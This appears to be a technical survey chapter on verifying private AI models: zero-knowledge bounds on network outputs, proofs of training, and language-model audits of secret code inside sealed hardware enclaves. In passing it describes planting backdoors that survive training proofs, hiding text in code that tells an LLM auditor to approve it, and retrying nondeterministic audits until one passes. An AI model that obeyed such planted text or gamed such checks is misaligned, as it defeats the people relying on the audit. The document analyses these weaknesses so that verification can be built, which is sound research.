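Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, proved limits of this kind for much larger networks. Their system, PANDA, handles statements of the form

    for all x in a box:  C × f(x) ≤ u

where the box gives a range for each input, f(x) is the list of output scores, and C and u are public numbers. For agent A, the statement could be that the score for defecting never exceeds the score for cooperating.

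PANDA relies on CROWN, an existing method that replaces each curved or bent function in the network with straight lines that enclose it. Suppose a small network chooses A's move from the stake x, in tens of millions of pounds, with x between 0 and 10. It defects if the following number is positive:

    D = x − 2 × max(0, x − 5) − 6

D rises from −6 to −1 at a stake of £50 million and then falls back to −6, so A never defects. To prove this, CROWN needs a straight line that the ReLU never falls below. One choice is 0, which gives D ≤ x − 6, and another is x − 5, which gives D ≤ 4 − x. Both bounds reach 4, so neither proves that D stays below 0.

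Splitting the range solves the problem:

    0 ≤ x ≤ 5:    the ReLU is 0,       so D = x − 6 ≤ −1
    5 ≤ x ≤ 10:   the ReLU is x − 5,   so D = 4 − x ≤ −1

These two lines prove that A cooperates at every stake up to £100 million, including stakes that nobody has tested. But a network with n neurons can require 2ⁿ cases. CROWN does not split the problem into cases, so it is fast but sometimes fails to certify a true statement.

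In PANDA, the owner runs CROWN privately, commits to the weights and all the intermediate bounds, and proves that each bound follows from earlier ones. The proof must also show that each straight line stays on the correct side of the function it replaces at every point in a range, and there are infinitely many. For S-shaped functions, which many networks use instead of ReLU, Zhong and colleagues reduced this to four checks. The gap between a line and a smooth curve is smallest either at an end of the range or where the two have the same slope, and an S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more than two points. If the line is on the correct side at both ends and at those two points, it is on the correct side everywhere in the range.

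They also compared PANDA with FairProof. Because Yadav and colleagues had not released their preparation software, Zhong and colleagues had to rewrite that part.

| ReLU network | FairProof, time to prove | PANDA, time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons | 66 seconds | 35 seconds |
| One hidden layer of 20 | 32 minutes of preparation, then no proof in any of five tests | 23 seconds |
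| Two hidden layers of 20 | Preparation unfinished after 12 hours | 43 seconds |
| Three hidden layers of 1,024 | Not reported | 226 seconds |

The largest of these networks recognises handwritten digits and has 2.9 million parameters. PANDA used one processor core, and checking its proof took about ten seconds. Generating proofs for networks of the same size with S-shaped functions took about five and a half minutes.

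CROWN certified nearly every digit image that the networks classified correctly. It did much worse on text, certifying 54 of 100 tests for a network that sorts medical questions by risk, and only 3 of 100 for one that decides whether a person or a bot wrote a message. The other 97 statements may have been false, or true but not provable with CROWN.

The prototype also uses versions of the cryptographic protocols that are not zero-knowledge, so Zhong and colleagues warn against using it to protect a secret model. They estimate that hiding the weights would increase proving time only by a small constant factor. They also have not proved that the system handles rounding safely. A valid proof shows that the rounded bounds passed the rounded checks, which does not strictly guarantee the property even for the integer version of the network. In their tests, PANDA certified everything that ordinary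 CROWN certified. According to Zhong and colleagues, a competing system, Azkaban, accounts for rounding rigorously, but its proofs are larger and take longer to make.

Llama 4 Maverick has about 140,000 times as many parameters as PANDA's largest network. CROWN's computation grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. A network ten times as deep and ten times as wide would take about 100,000 times as long, so a computation that took 226 seconds would take roughly 260 days on one core. The bounds also tend to loosen with each layer, so even that much computation might not produce a certificate.

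### Other ways to certify a region

*FairZK* certified a larger network, with 47 million parameters, in 343 seconds by proving a property of groups. Its proof uses the weights and summary statistics about the population, such as how much average income differs between two groups. For a simple weighted sum, this is easy to calculate. If a model multiplies income by 0.5 and debt by −0.2, and the groups differ on average by 0.4 in income and 0.5 in debt, their average scores differ by

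    0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

For a neural network, the calculation also needs limits on how far individuals differ from their group's average and on how much each layer can magnify a difference. The result holds for any set of applicants that matches the statistics, so the lender cannot fit its model to a particular test set.

Both PANDA and FairProof require the customer to reveal the input. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) runs CROWN as a joint computation between the model's owner and the data's owner, so that neither sees the other's secrets. The computation took between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection. B could use this method to ask about a confidential game. But the method assumes that both sides follow the protocol, so it gives B no protection if A's owner cheats.

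*Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) builds on FairProof but proves a sample of the network's runs, selected with verifiable randomness. This should scale better, but a probabilistic certificate, like a test set, can miss a rare trigger.

### Checking a formal proof without seeing it

In PANDA, the owner finds the bounds in private, by any method, and the zero-knowledge proof shows only that they are valid. The same approach works for any property that someone can prove formally. The owner first finds a formal proof about the committed program, much as FairBot searches for a proof about its opponent, and then proves in zero knowledge that every step follows the rules of logic.

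Crêpe, the tool presented in *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, does this for regular expressions, the patterns programs use to search or filter text. The pattern a* matches any number of a's, including none. The pattern (a*a)* matches exactly the same texts, but some software takes far longer to process it. Given a text of 60 a's followed by a b, the software may have to try at least 2³⁰ paths, about a billion, before rejecting it. In 2019, a pattern with a similar problem caused a 27-minute worldwide outage at the internet company Cloudflare.

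A company that replaces such a pattern may want to prove, without revealing its filter, that the new one matches the same texts. Testing sample texts can't prove this, because texts can have any length. The formal proof instead relies on what each pattern can still match after reading one letter.

1. Both patterns match the empty text, and neither matches a text containing any letter other than a.
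2. After reading an a, the pattern a* can still match exactly what it could before.
3. After reading an a, (a*a)* becomes a longer pattern, L, which also matches the empty text.
4. After reading another a, L becomes L again.

Each further a leads back to the same pair of patterns, L and a*, and either both allow the text to end there or neither does. The two original patterns therefore match the same texts of every length. Coinduction is the rule that allows a proof to stop once it reaches such a loop.

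When Crêpe checks a proof in zero knowledge, the verifier learns that each step is valid but not what it contains. In tests on hundreds of proofs, Crêpe validated 84% in 15 seconds or less. The patterns in these tests were 2 to 60 characters long.

Two equivalent regular expressions always have a proof of this kind, and an algorithm can find it given enough time. Most programming languages are too expressive for any such guarantee. But researchers have also built zero-knowledge checkers for proofs in Boolean logic, in a logic that covers simple arithmetic, and in the logic behind Lean. In principle, an owner could therefore certify any program property that Lean can express, if someone finds the proof.

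### What the known limits rule out

Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, shows that some ways of finding such proofs cannot work in general. It applies to any property of a program's behavior, rather than its text, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

The argument is short. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever defects. Take any program P that never defects, and build this one:

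    run P
    then defect

The new program defects exactly when P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any such P finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

The theorem rules out a checker that is always correct and always gives an answer. It allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and a proof about one particular program. It also doesn't apply to a neural network that runs once on an input of limited size, because the network always stops and has only finitely many possible inputs. The theorem becomes relevant again for agents that can call a network repeatedly, write notes and run other programs with no fixed limit.

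For a single ReLU network, the obstacle is computing time. In 2017, Guy Katz and others showed that exact verification is NP-hard. Anyone can quickly check whether a particular input makes the network behave in a specified way. But nobody knows a method that, given a range for each input value, quickly finds such an input whenever one exists, and most computer scientists believe there is no such method.

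This also makes it harder to prove that a property holds for every input than to prove that some input violates it. An input that violates the property is short evidence, and zero-knowledge proofs can handle any claim with short evidence. There may be no short proof that no such input exists. On the usual assumptions, the result rules out a fast method that gives the right answer for every ReLU network, but it doesn't prevent CROWN from quickly certifying many of them.

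Nobody can certify that a model is honest because the predicate to prove is missing, a problem that neither result explains. The predicate would have to specify which numbers inside the network represent its beliefs and which sentences contradict them. Even robustness is hard to define for text. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a medical model whose risk rating should not change because of a typo or a synonym. But adding "no" before "chest pain" is also a small edit, and it should change the rating.

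Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient inspection can detect certain hidden behaviours in some trained models. An auditor therefore cannot expect to find everything wrong with a stranger's model. But B can ask A's owner for a proof and refuse to cooperate without one.

None of these limits prevents an owner from building a model that is easy to verify. They apply to methods that must work for arbitrary programs or networks, while the owner can choose a program whose proof is simple. For example, A's owner could put a fixed rule around the network:

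    move = network(game)
    IF the opponent has a valid certificate THEN play C
    ELSE play move

The proof that this program cooperates with every certified opponent takes a few lines and holds whatever the network computes, even if it has 400 billion parameters or a backdoor. After retraining the network, the owner needs a new commitment but can reuse the formal proof.

The rule controls only the final move. Before the game, the network might send B a message that persuades it to raise the stakes or accept worse terms. A rule that replaces D with C is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write one that blocks every misleading sentence.

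## Proving how a model was trained

Nobody can yet prove much about how a large network will respond to inputs it has never received. Its owner may still be able to prove how it was made, with a statement such as "these weights came from this procedure, applied to data that passed this filter". Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write the first half of such a statement as

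    c_M opens to M,   c_D opens to D,   and   M = Train(D)

Here M is the hidden model, D is the hidden training data, c_M and c_D are the commitments to them, and Train is a public procedure. The filter adds a condition on D, for example that every item came from a licensed archive. Cryptographers call this a proof of training.

### One training step as a statement

Training repeats one small calculation many times. Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 2, and predicts w × x. The next training example has x = 3 and a correct answer of 9. The procedure tries to reduce the loss, which here is half the square of the error:

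    prediction:   2 × 3 = 6
    error:        6 − 9 = −3
    gradient:     −3 × 3 = −9
    new weight:   2 − 0.1 × (−9) = 2.9

The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight rises. The procedure moves the weight slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient, and the prediction improves from 6 to 8.7.

A proof of this step has to show that

- the example is the one that the committed dataset and shuffling order prescribe for this step
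- the gradient follows from the example and the old weight
- the update rule turns the old weight into the new one.

The next step starts from the new weight, so the proofs of both steps must contain the same commitment to that weight. Otherwise the trainer could prove honest steps for one model and then continue training a different one.

A real network does the same with millions or billions of weights and a batch of examples. For each matrix multiplication that produces the prediction, computing the gradient takes about two more. Proving a training step therefore takes roughly three times as much work as proving the model's outputs on the same batch. The trainer also has to commit to the weights again at every step, because training changes them, whereas a provider that proves replies can reuse one commitment. Proving the whole run requires repeating this work for every step.

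*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which proves training steps with a version of the sumcheck protocol. Each new proof also shows that the earlier proofs were valid, so the last one covers the whole run. That final proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, however many steps the run had.

The trainer gets no such saving. Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, with batches of 16 images. One pass through 50,000 images is 3,125 steps, which would take about 33 days to prove at that speed. *zkDL* (2023) presented a system that proves many layers and steps in parallel. This is possible because a trainer who has finished the run already knows all the intermediate values. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based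 Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), the system proves a step for a network of 10 million parameters in tens of seconds.

For the filter, the trainer can use the commitment to the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the trainer first proves that the committed model came from the committed data. Auditors can later choose a function of the data or the weights, and the trainer proves the function's result without having to prove the training again.

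### Checking decision trees without growing them again

For some models, a verifier does not need to follow the training steps. ZKBoost makes this possible for XGBoost, a method banks use for tasks such as detecting fraud. An XGBoost model is a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

The program grows a tree by trying many splits at each branching point and sorting the records into branches. Repeating this in zero knowledge takes a lot of computation because the proof has to hide which record went where. Melissaris and colleagues start from the finished trees instead.

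1. The prover sends every record through every tree, noting which leaf it reaches and how the prediction changes.
2. It adds up the errors at each leaf. The total at each branching point is the sum of the totals below it.
3. It proves that each split scores at least as well as every alternative, and that each leaf has the correct value.

The first step gives the predictions that each tree started from, so the prover can handle all the trees in parallel.

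For example, take four borrowers with incomes of 1, 2, 3 and 4, of whom the first two defaulted. The model starts by giving everyone a 50% chance of default, so its errors are −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. To score a split, XGBoost computes G²/(H + 1) for each side and adds the results, where G is the sum of the errors and H is 0.25 per borrower:

    split after income 1:   0.25/1.25 + 0.25/1.75 = 0.34
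    split after income 2:   1/1.5 + 1/1.5         = 1.33
    split after income 3:   0.25/1.75 + 0.25/1.25 = 0.34

A tree that splits anywhere else fails the check. Like Sable, ZKBoost uses modular arithmetic, so Melissaris and colleagues added range checks to stop a cheating prover from presenting a worse split as the best.

The proof for 100 trees took 19 minutes on a medical dataset of 569 records and 22 minutes on one of about 30,000 credit card clients. The largest test, on land-cover data, took 53 minutes. The time grows in proportion to the number of trees but depends little on the number of records. The prover and verifier exchanged between 52 and 154 GB of data. The proof convinces only the verifier who took part. The trees must be trained with an integer version of XGBoost, whose accuracy was within 1% of the original's.

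Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, take another shortcut by proving that the final model is close to the best possible one for the data. This suits simple models such as logistic regression, whose loss normally has a single lowest point. The gradient is zero at that point, so a very small gradient is evidence that the model is close to it, however it was trained. A deep network's loss has many low points, and its final weights contain no comparable evidence of how it was trained.

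### zkLLMPoT proves a result, not the training

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call their system a proof of training for large language models. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and a range of acceptable values. The trainer then commits to the finished weights before seeing the test texts, as in Luck and colleagues' repair for test scores. After the auditor reveals the texts, the trainer proves what value the committed model reaches on them, and the auditor checks that it is in the range.

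The usual measure is loss, which is based on the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Liang and colleagues give an example from earlier work, in which extra training on biomedical papers reduced the average loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. This means the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 27% to 37%.

None of these steps involves training. Liang and colleagues deliberately leave the gradients, updates and training data out of the statement, so the computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long training takes. The proof uses a second model, as a reference, only if the auditor wants to compare two versions. In that case, the trainer commits to both and proves that the later one scores better. Even this proof doesn't show that the later model came from the earlier one.

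The result is therefore a certified test score. Someone who had stolen the model or trained it on forbidden data could get the same certificate. Liang and colleagues warn against reading it as a broader guarantee of safety or provenance.

The estimates cover 14 model designs with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, using one Nvidia A100 GPU and a single text of 512 tokens. Proving takes 16 seconds for the smallest model and 131 seconds for the largest, and verification takes less than half a second. The trainer also has to commit to the weights once, which takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model. Proving a test with 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours for the largest model.

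These times are sums of benchmarks for separate operations, run on synthetic numbers with the dimensions of the real models. Nobody timed a complete proof for a trained model. Liang and colleagues also compare their speed with that of earlier systems, but the systems prove different things:

| System | What the proof covers | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 15 minutes |
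| ZkAudit | One training step | Image classifier, 3.5 million parameters | 5.5 minutes |
| ZKBoost | A whole training run | 100 decision trees | 19 to 53 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's loss on one text | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds (estimated) |

### A proposal for the largest models

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a way to verify the training itself at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. They aim to add less than 10% to the cost of training. They argue that companies would not accept a system that doubled the cost of a $100 million run, and cite an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

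Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also want governments to have a working method before negotiating any agreement on AI development. Special chips could do the same job, but they expect these to take six to ten years and to depend on a few manufacturers. They estimate that their own system could reach a deployable proof of concept in about three years.

The trainer first commits to the training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights. During the run, its GPUs publish fingerprints of intermediate results at every step, while a device trusted by the auditor records fingerprints of the traffic between computers. The auditor later picks steps at random, and the trainer repeats the selected calculations and proves that the results match the fingerprints.

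This proof covers the GPUs' own floating-point arithmetic, so the trainer doesn't need an integer version. But Freivalds' cheap check fails there, because rounding makes the two sides differ even for an honest product. The auditor instead selects 4,605 entries of each matrix product and has the trainer prove each one. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is

    0.99^4,605 ≈ 10⁻²⁰

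Only some of the parts exist:

| Part | Status | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Making GPU calculations exactly repeatable | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s | 1.6% to 8.2% of training |
| Fingerprinting intermediate results | Early version measured, better version planned | 1.6% to 3.3% now, 0.5% to 1.5% planned |
| Proving a sample of the calculations | Estimated | About 0.33% of a $100 million run |
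| Device that fingerprints network traffic | Open-hardware version not built | Not part of the trainer's overhead |
| Proof of the gradient calculation in GPU arithmetic | Not shown even for a million parameters | Unknown |

With the early fingerprinting software, the upper end of the range would be about 11.5%, which misses the target. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and call the proof of the gradient calculation the riskiest. If that proof had a fundamental obstacle, they would have to redesign the protocol.

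Spot checks can also miss a small number of false steps, and better engineering will not change that. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 steps of a run with 100,000. If the trainer falsified 1% of the steps, the auditor has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing them all. If the trainer falsified only one, the auditor has a 99% chance of missing it, and the trainer could in principle use that one step to replace the weights with another model's. At about $14,000 per complete step, proving all 100,000 would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training.

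The first version would cover only the initial training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It would exclude mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Developers rely on such later stages to shape how a model treats people and other agents, so a proof of initial training alone would omit much of the history that matters to agent B.

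Proving some fine-tuning is already practical. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe VeriLoRA, which proves a step of LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Proving a step takes about 250 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, so 1,000 steps would take about three days.

### From history to conduct

For some purposes, only a model's training history matters. European law, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the frontier proposal, a trainer who secretly used twice the declared data would have to draw on undeclared items about half the time. Seven random checks would catch this with probability 1 − 1/2⁷, or about 99%.

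Agent B cares about A's training history only as evidence of what A will do in their game. If the training procedure is exactly repeatable and the data, initial weights and random numbers it uses are all public, it can produce only one model. Proving the history then amounts to proving identity, and anyone with enough computing power can train a copy and test it. When the data are secret, the same claim about training could be true of many different models, so B needs a reason to think that all or nearly all of them would cooperate.

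Mathematics sometimes supplies that reason. Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure that limits how much any one record can affect the result. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

    P(Train(D) is in S)  ≤  e^ε × P(Train(D′) is in S)

The most common method limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. Its guarantee includes a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1, adding one record can raise the probability of getting a model that defects against B by at most about 11%. No test of the finished model could establish this limit, because it concerns the models that training might have produced from other data.

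The guarantee weakens quickly for groups of records. For 100 records the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so someone who planted that many could have a large effect on the model. The proof is also slow. Liang and colleagues report that a system called Confidential-DPproof took about 100 hours for a model with 41,000 parameters.

Tests of other models trained the same way can also justify a prediction about A. Suppose a laboratory trains 300 models by the same procedure with different random numbers, and none of them defects in a set of test games. By the 3/n rule, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of models trained this way would defect in those games. If A's owner proves that A came from the same procedure, B can expect A to behave like the others.

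This works only if somebody else chose A's random numbers. An owner who picks them could train 1,000 models, keep one that defects, and give a valid proof of its history. The evidence also doesn't exist for the largest models, since 300 training runs at $100 million each would cost $30 billion.

Without a theorem or a record of similar models, B learns very little from a proof of the training procedure. Suppose A's training rewarded it for cooperating in a million games with stakes up to £1 million, and A's owner proves every step. A model that always cooperates and one that defects above £1 million would have earned the same reward, so B cannot determine from the proof which of them it will face in a game worth £100 million.

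A complete history rules out one kind of fraud that tests would probably miss. An owner who trains a model honestly and then edits its weights to add a backdoor cannot prove that the edited weights came from the training. The owner would have to put the backdoor into the data, the random numbers or the initial weights. The frontier proposal leaves proof of where the initial weights came from to a later version, so a trainer could start from a model that already had the backdoor and truthfully prove that all the training since then used clean data.

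### The data that were left out

If the proof covers every training step and the initial weights are known to be random, no data outside the committed set entered the training directly. The model may still have learned what the excluded data contained, because the committed set could include a summary of a banned document or text generated by another model trained on it.

The filter can also let forbidden documents through. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a random sample of the data and proving what share it flags. If it flags none of 8,635 sampled documents, the 3/n rule still allows for nearly 350,000 flagged documents in a collection of a billion. A trainer can also write documents that teach the forbidden material in words the classifier doesn't recognise.

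With zkLLMPoT, an auditor can look for signs that a model was trained on a particular text by measuring the model's loss on it. An unusually low loss suggests that the model memorised the text during training. A normal loss doesn't show that the text was absent from the training data, because models don't memorise all their training data.

Leaving out genuine records can also bias a model. Suppose a bank has data on 100 past borrowers from one district, of whom 80 repaid. If it drops 60 of those who repaid, the remaining data show a repayment rate of 20 out of 40, or 50%. The bank can prove that every record it used is authentic and that it trained the model correctly, but the model will still treat the district as much riskier than it is.

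To prevent this, someone other than the trainer, such as a credit bureau, must commit to the complete set of records, and the trainer must prove that the training used all of them. This works for a list of loans, which has a definite end, but no one could commit to a complete set of everything a language model should have read.

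## Private code judged by a language model in sealed hardware

Every certificate described so far needs an exact statement, such as a test score, a limit on a network's outputs or a training procedure. Agent B may care more about whether agent A handles B's data in good faith. An experienced programmer could form an opinion by checking A's code for places where it copies B's messages to another server or keeps them longer than promised. But nobody can write "good faith" as a predicate, and A's owner won't show the code to a stranger.

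A language model can also read code, and the computer running it can then delete everything the model has read. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes an audit in which a language model examines private code inside an enclave, a part of a processor designed to hide its code and data even from the machine's owner. The enclave releases only the verdict and a hash of the code.

### What attestation and proofs leave open

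An enclave's chip can sign a statement that includes a hash of the program it loaded. B can identify a public program by computing its hash and comparing the two, but if the program is secret, B learns only that some program with that hash is running. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that an enclave faithfully runs whatever code it receives, so attestation cannot show that an agent's intent is legitimate.

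A zero-knowledge proof could show that the hidden code has some property, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* identifies two problems with this approach for agents with proprietary code:

- The proof is about a fixed file, and B has no assurance that the agent it is dealing with is running that file.
- The properties that matter most, such as the absence of known vulnerabilities or compliance with a data-handling policy, are too open-ended to translate into equations.

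The first problem is model switching again. The survey overstates this problem by calling it fundamental. Proofs of inference prevent switching for a model's replies and could in principle cover an agent's other computations, though this would take a lot of computation for an agent that runs many tools. Faster proofs would not solve the second problem.

### From private code to an attested reply

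For agents A and B, the audit would work as follows.

1. A's owner and B agree on an auditor, which consists of a language model, its instructions and the program that runs it. Both sides can inspect all three.
2. The auditor starts in an enclave, and the chip attests its hash. A's owner checks the hash and then sends A's code in encrypted form.
3. The auditor reads the code and reaches a verdict.
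4. The enclave releases the verdict and the hash of A's code, with the chip's signature on both, and deletes the code.
5. A runs in an enclave too. When it replies to B, the chip attests the reply together with the hash of the running code, and B checks that this is the hash in the audit.

This is the two-step chain from the insurance example, with a chip's signature in place of each proof.

In practice, the hashes in steps 4 and 5 may differ even if A's owner is honest. Programmers write source code, which an auditor can read, and a compiler turns it into the program that runs. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, therefore uses a second enclave that compiles the source and certifies which program came out. B then makes three comparisons:

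    source hash in the audit      =  source hash in the build
    build settings in the audit   =  build settings in the build
    program hash in the build     =  hash of the program now running

If any of the three checks fails, A's owner may have submitted one program for audit and deployed another. Even if all three succeed, the program may load outside libraries when it runs, and those can change without changing the program's hash. The machine running A therefore has to attest the libraries separately.

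Neither side has to take the other's word about the code, but both have to trust other things:

| Step | What A's owner trusts | What B trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | Its questions will not expose secrets | It judges well and is hard to fool |
| Reading the code | The chip and the auditor program keep the code hidden | The chip runs the agreed auditor unaltered |
| Releasing the verdict | The verdict and hash give away nothing important | Nobody has stolen the chip's signing key |
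| Compiling the code | The second enclave also keeps the code hidden | The compiler adds nothing harmful |
| Running A | The chip hides A's code from whoever runs the machine | The chip reports the running program correctly |

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* states that the hash leaks no information about the code, but Imamura adds the condition that the file must be too unpredictable to guess. Suppose A keeps its threshold for paying extortion in a short settings file, and B knows everything in the file except that number. If the threshold is a whole number of pounds up to one million, B can hash every possible version and find the match in seconds. Adding a long random number to the file prevents this.

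### Hanson's sealed inspection

The economist Robin Hanson described an earlier version of this idea in *The Age of Em* (2016), which imagines a society of minds copied from human brains into computers. Two such minds considering a deal can put a copy of each into a sealed computer. Each copy studies the other side's code, perhaps for several hours, and sends its original one of three answers about the deal: yes, no, or maybe. The computer then deletes both copies and everything they learned.

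Hanson's scheme doesn't need an auditor that both sides accept, because each side sends an inspector with its own aims and judgement. This also makes the scheme easier to abuse, because B and its copy could agree beforehand that "maybe" means "A would pay to prevent £1.1 million of damage". A would see an ordinary answer and never learn what it meant. The homomorphic protocol has the same weakness, since B writes the checking program in private. With an agreed auditor, A's owner can read the auditor's instructions before sending any code.

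### How well a language model judges code

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype in which B's side may question the auditor. A's owner first commits to the hash of every file. The auditor then searches and reads the files to answer each of B's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A filter blocks any other output.

A's owner also limits the number of questions, typically to about 40. Each answer is one of four options and carries at most two bits, so 40 answers can reveal at most 80 bits. That isn't enough to recover a 256-bit encryption key, but B needs only 20 yes-or-no questions to find A's extortion threshold. A's owner can read the questions in an encrypted log, but only after the session, when B already knows the threshold. An owner with small secrets would do better to approve a fixed list of questions in advance.

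Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers. Two of the five main questions were whether the code matched the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. When Rowstron repeated the test with a randomly chosen wrong paper for each codebase, the system answered "no" to both questions every time. It also found that an early draft of Rowstron's own paper described query limits that the code did not yet implement.

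The other three questions were about the code alone: whether it was complete and tested, whether it was production or prototype quality, and whether it implemented cryptography correctly. The code was the same in both runs, so these answers should not have changed, but 18 of them did. Rowstron reports this as less than 20% of the answers, which is true only of all 105 answers; it is 29% of the 63 answers to these three questions. Rowstron found that the changed verdicts were mostly borderline, but did not check every verdict by hand.

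The question "Does this agent handle my data in good faith?" is more like these three questions than like a comparison of code with a paper. If the verdict can change between runs, a dishonest owner can try slightly different versions of the code until one passes. Limiting attempts, as for test scores, would not prevent this, because the auditor is open to inspection and the owner can run uncounted trials privately. Imamura warns that developers can run many audits and present only the favourable ones, and recommends that the party relying on the audit prescribe its settings. This stops an owner from choosing an easy audit, but the owner can still practise on the prescribed one. B can make practice less useful by writing new questions after A's owner has fixed the files, which is similar to Luck and colleagues' fix for test scores.

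An owner could also hide text in the code that tells the auditor to approve it. Rowstron has both sides sign a record of every file the auditor read, so an investigator could later find the hidden text and prove who supplied it, but he doesn't claim to prevent the attack. Like OATH's later audits, the record gives B little protection against an owner who needs to cheat only once. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists as an open research question how reliable such audits are and how to protect them against code written to pass.

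The auditor also can't work out how a neural network will behave by reading a billion weights, though it can follow a few thousand lines of code and the instructions written for the network. If A's code passes each decision to such a network, the auditor has to test the network, and tests can miss rare failures.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system for running such tests on hidden weights. It has three steps.

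1. If the model is too large for the enclave, an enclave compresses it and certifies that the smaller model came from the larger one.
2. The provider sends the encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes the overall score with the hashes of the model and the test.
3. To serve customers, another enclave loads the model only if its hash matches the published one. Each reply comes with an attestation linking the model, the customer's prompt, the reply and the score.

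The provider never sees the test questions, so the auditor can reuse them on the next model. With an ordinary proof of a test score, the auditor would need new questions. The enclave also attests the output of ordinary floating-point software, so the provider doesn't need an integer version of its model. However, compression creates a similar gap, because Schnabl and colleagues allow a provider to serve the full model based on the compressed model's score, although the two can behave differently.

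They tested the design on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no GPU, so they compared it with an ordinary processor and with a GPU:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
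| No enclave, four processor cores, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, one GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave reduced speed by only 10%, but it needed a larger rented machine, which made it 2.2 times as expensive as the same processor cores without an enclave. Using a processor instead of a GPU multiplied the cost by another 22. Together these make the enclave about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but the measurements show that this is the ratio between the two set-ups without an enclave.)

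Some newer GPUs can work with enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that using one could reduce the overhead to about five times. FlashProve's proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. The first figure is a price for a small model and the second is GPU time for a large one, so they aren't directly comparable, but enclaves have a clear advantage once they can use GPUs.

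None of these prototypes ran a language model that judges code inside a real enclave. Schnabl and colleagues used a real enclave, but their language model was being audited. Imamura also used a real enclave, but the auditor was Bandit, a conventional program that scans Python code for security faults. Rowstron used a language model as the auditor but only emulated the enclave. The model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran on a remote service, so Google could see any code sent to it, and a chip's attestation would not have covered the model.

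### Trusting a chip or trusting mathematics

An enclave can certify the output of almost any program, because it runs the program normally and signs the result. The overhead is roughly a constant factor, even for a long software build or an audit by a large language model. An enclave can also reduce the overhead of using formal proofs. Imamura suggests that a developer could submit a private proof about the code, which a checker inside the enclave would verify without revealing the proof or the code. If the enclave was secure, this would give B the certainty of a formal proof about the code in the case of agent A's fixed rule about certified opponents, without a zero-knowledge proof system.

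That condition is the main drawback of the approach. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves or forge their attestations, sometimes with cheap equipment and physical access to the machine. It therefore matters who keeps the machine, because A's owner could use that access to forge a good verdict and B could use it to steal A's code. Imamura recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company with tightly controlled data centres. With Nitro, Amazon supplies both the security hardware and the data centre, so both sides would have to trust one company for both.

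Anyone who stole a signing key could certify any verdict about any program until the manufacturer revoked the key. Honest owners would then have to repeat the audits they had run on the affected version of the hardware. Revocation also cannot make leaked code secret again. With a zero-knowledge proof, A's owner can keep the code on its own machines, so a flaw that let people prove false statements would not by itself expose the code.

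Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each customer can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a verdict harder to fake, but it also makes a leak more likely, since breaking any one enclave is enough to expose the secrets.

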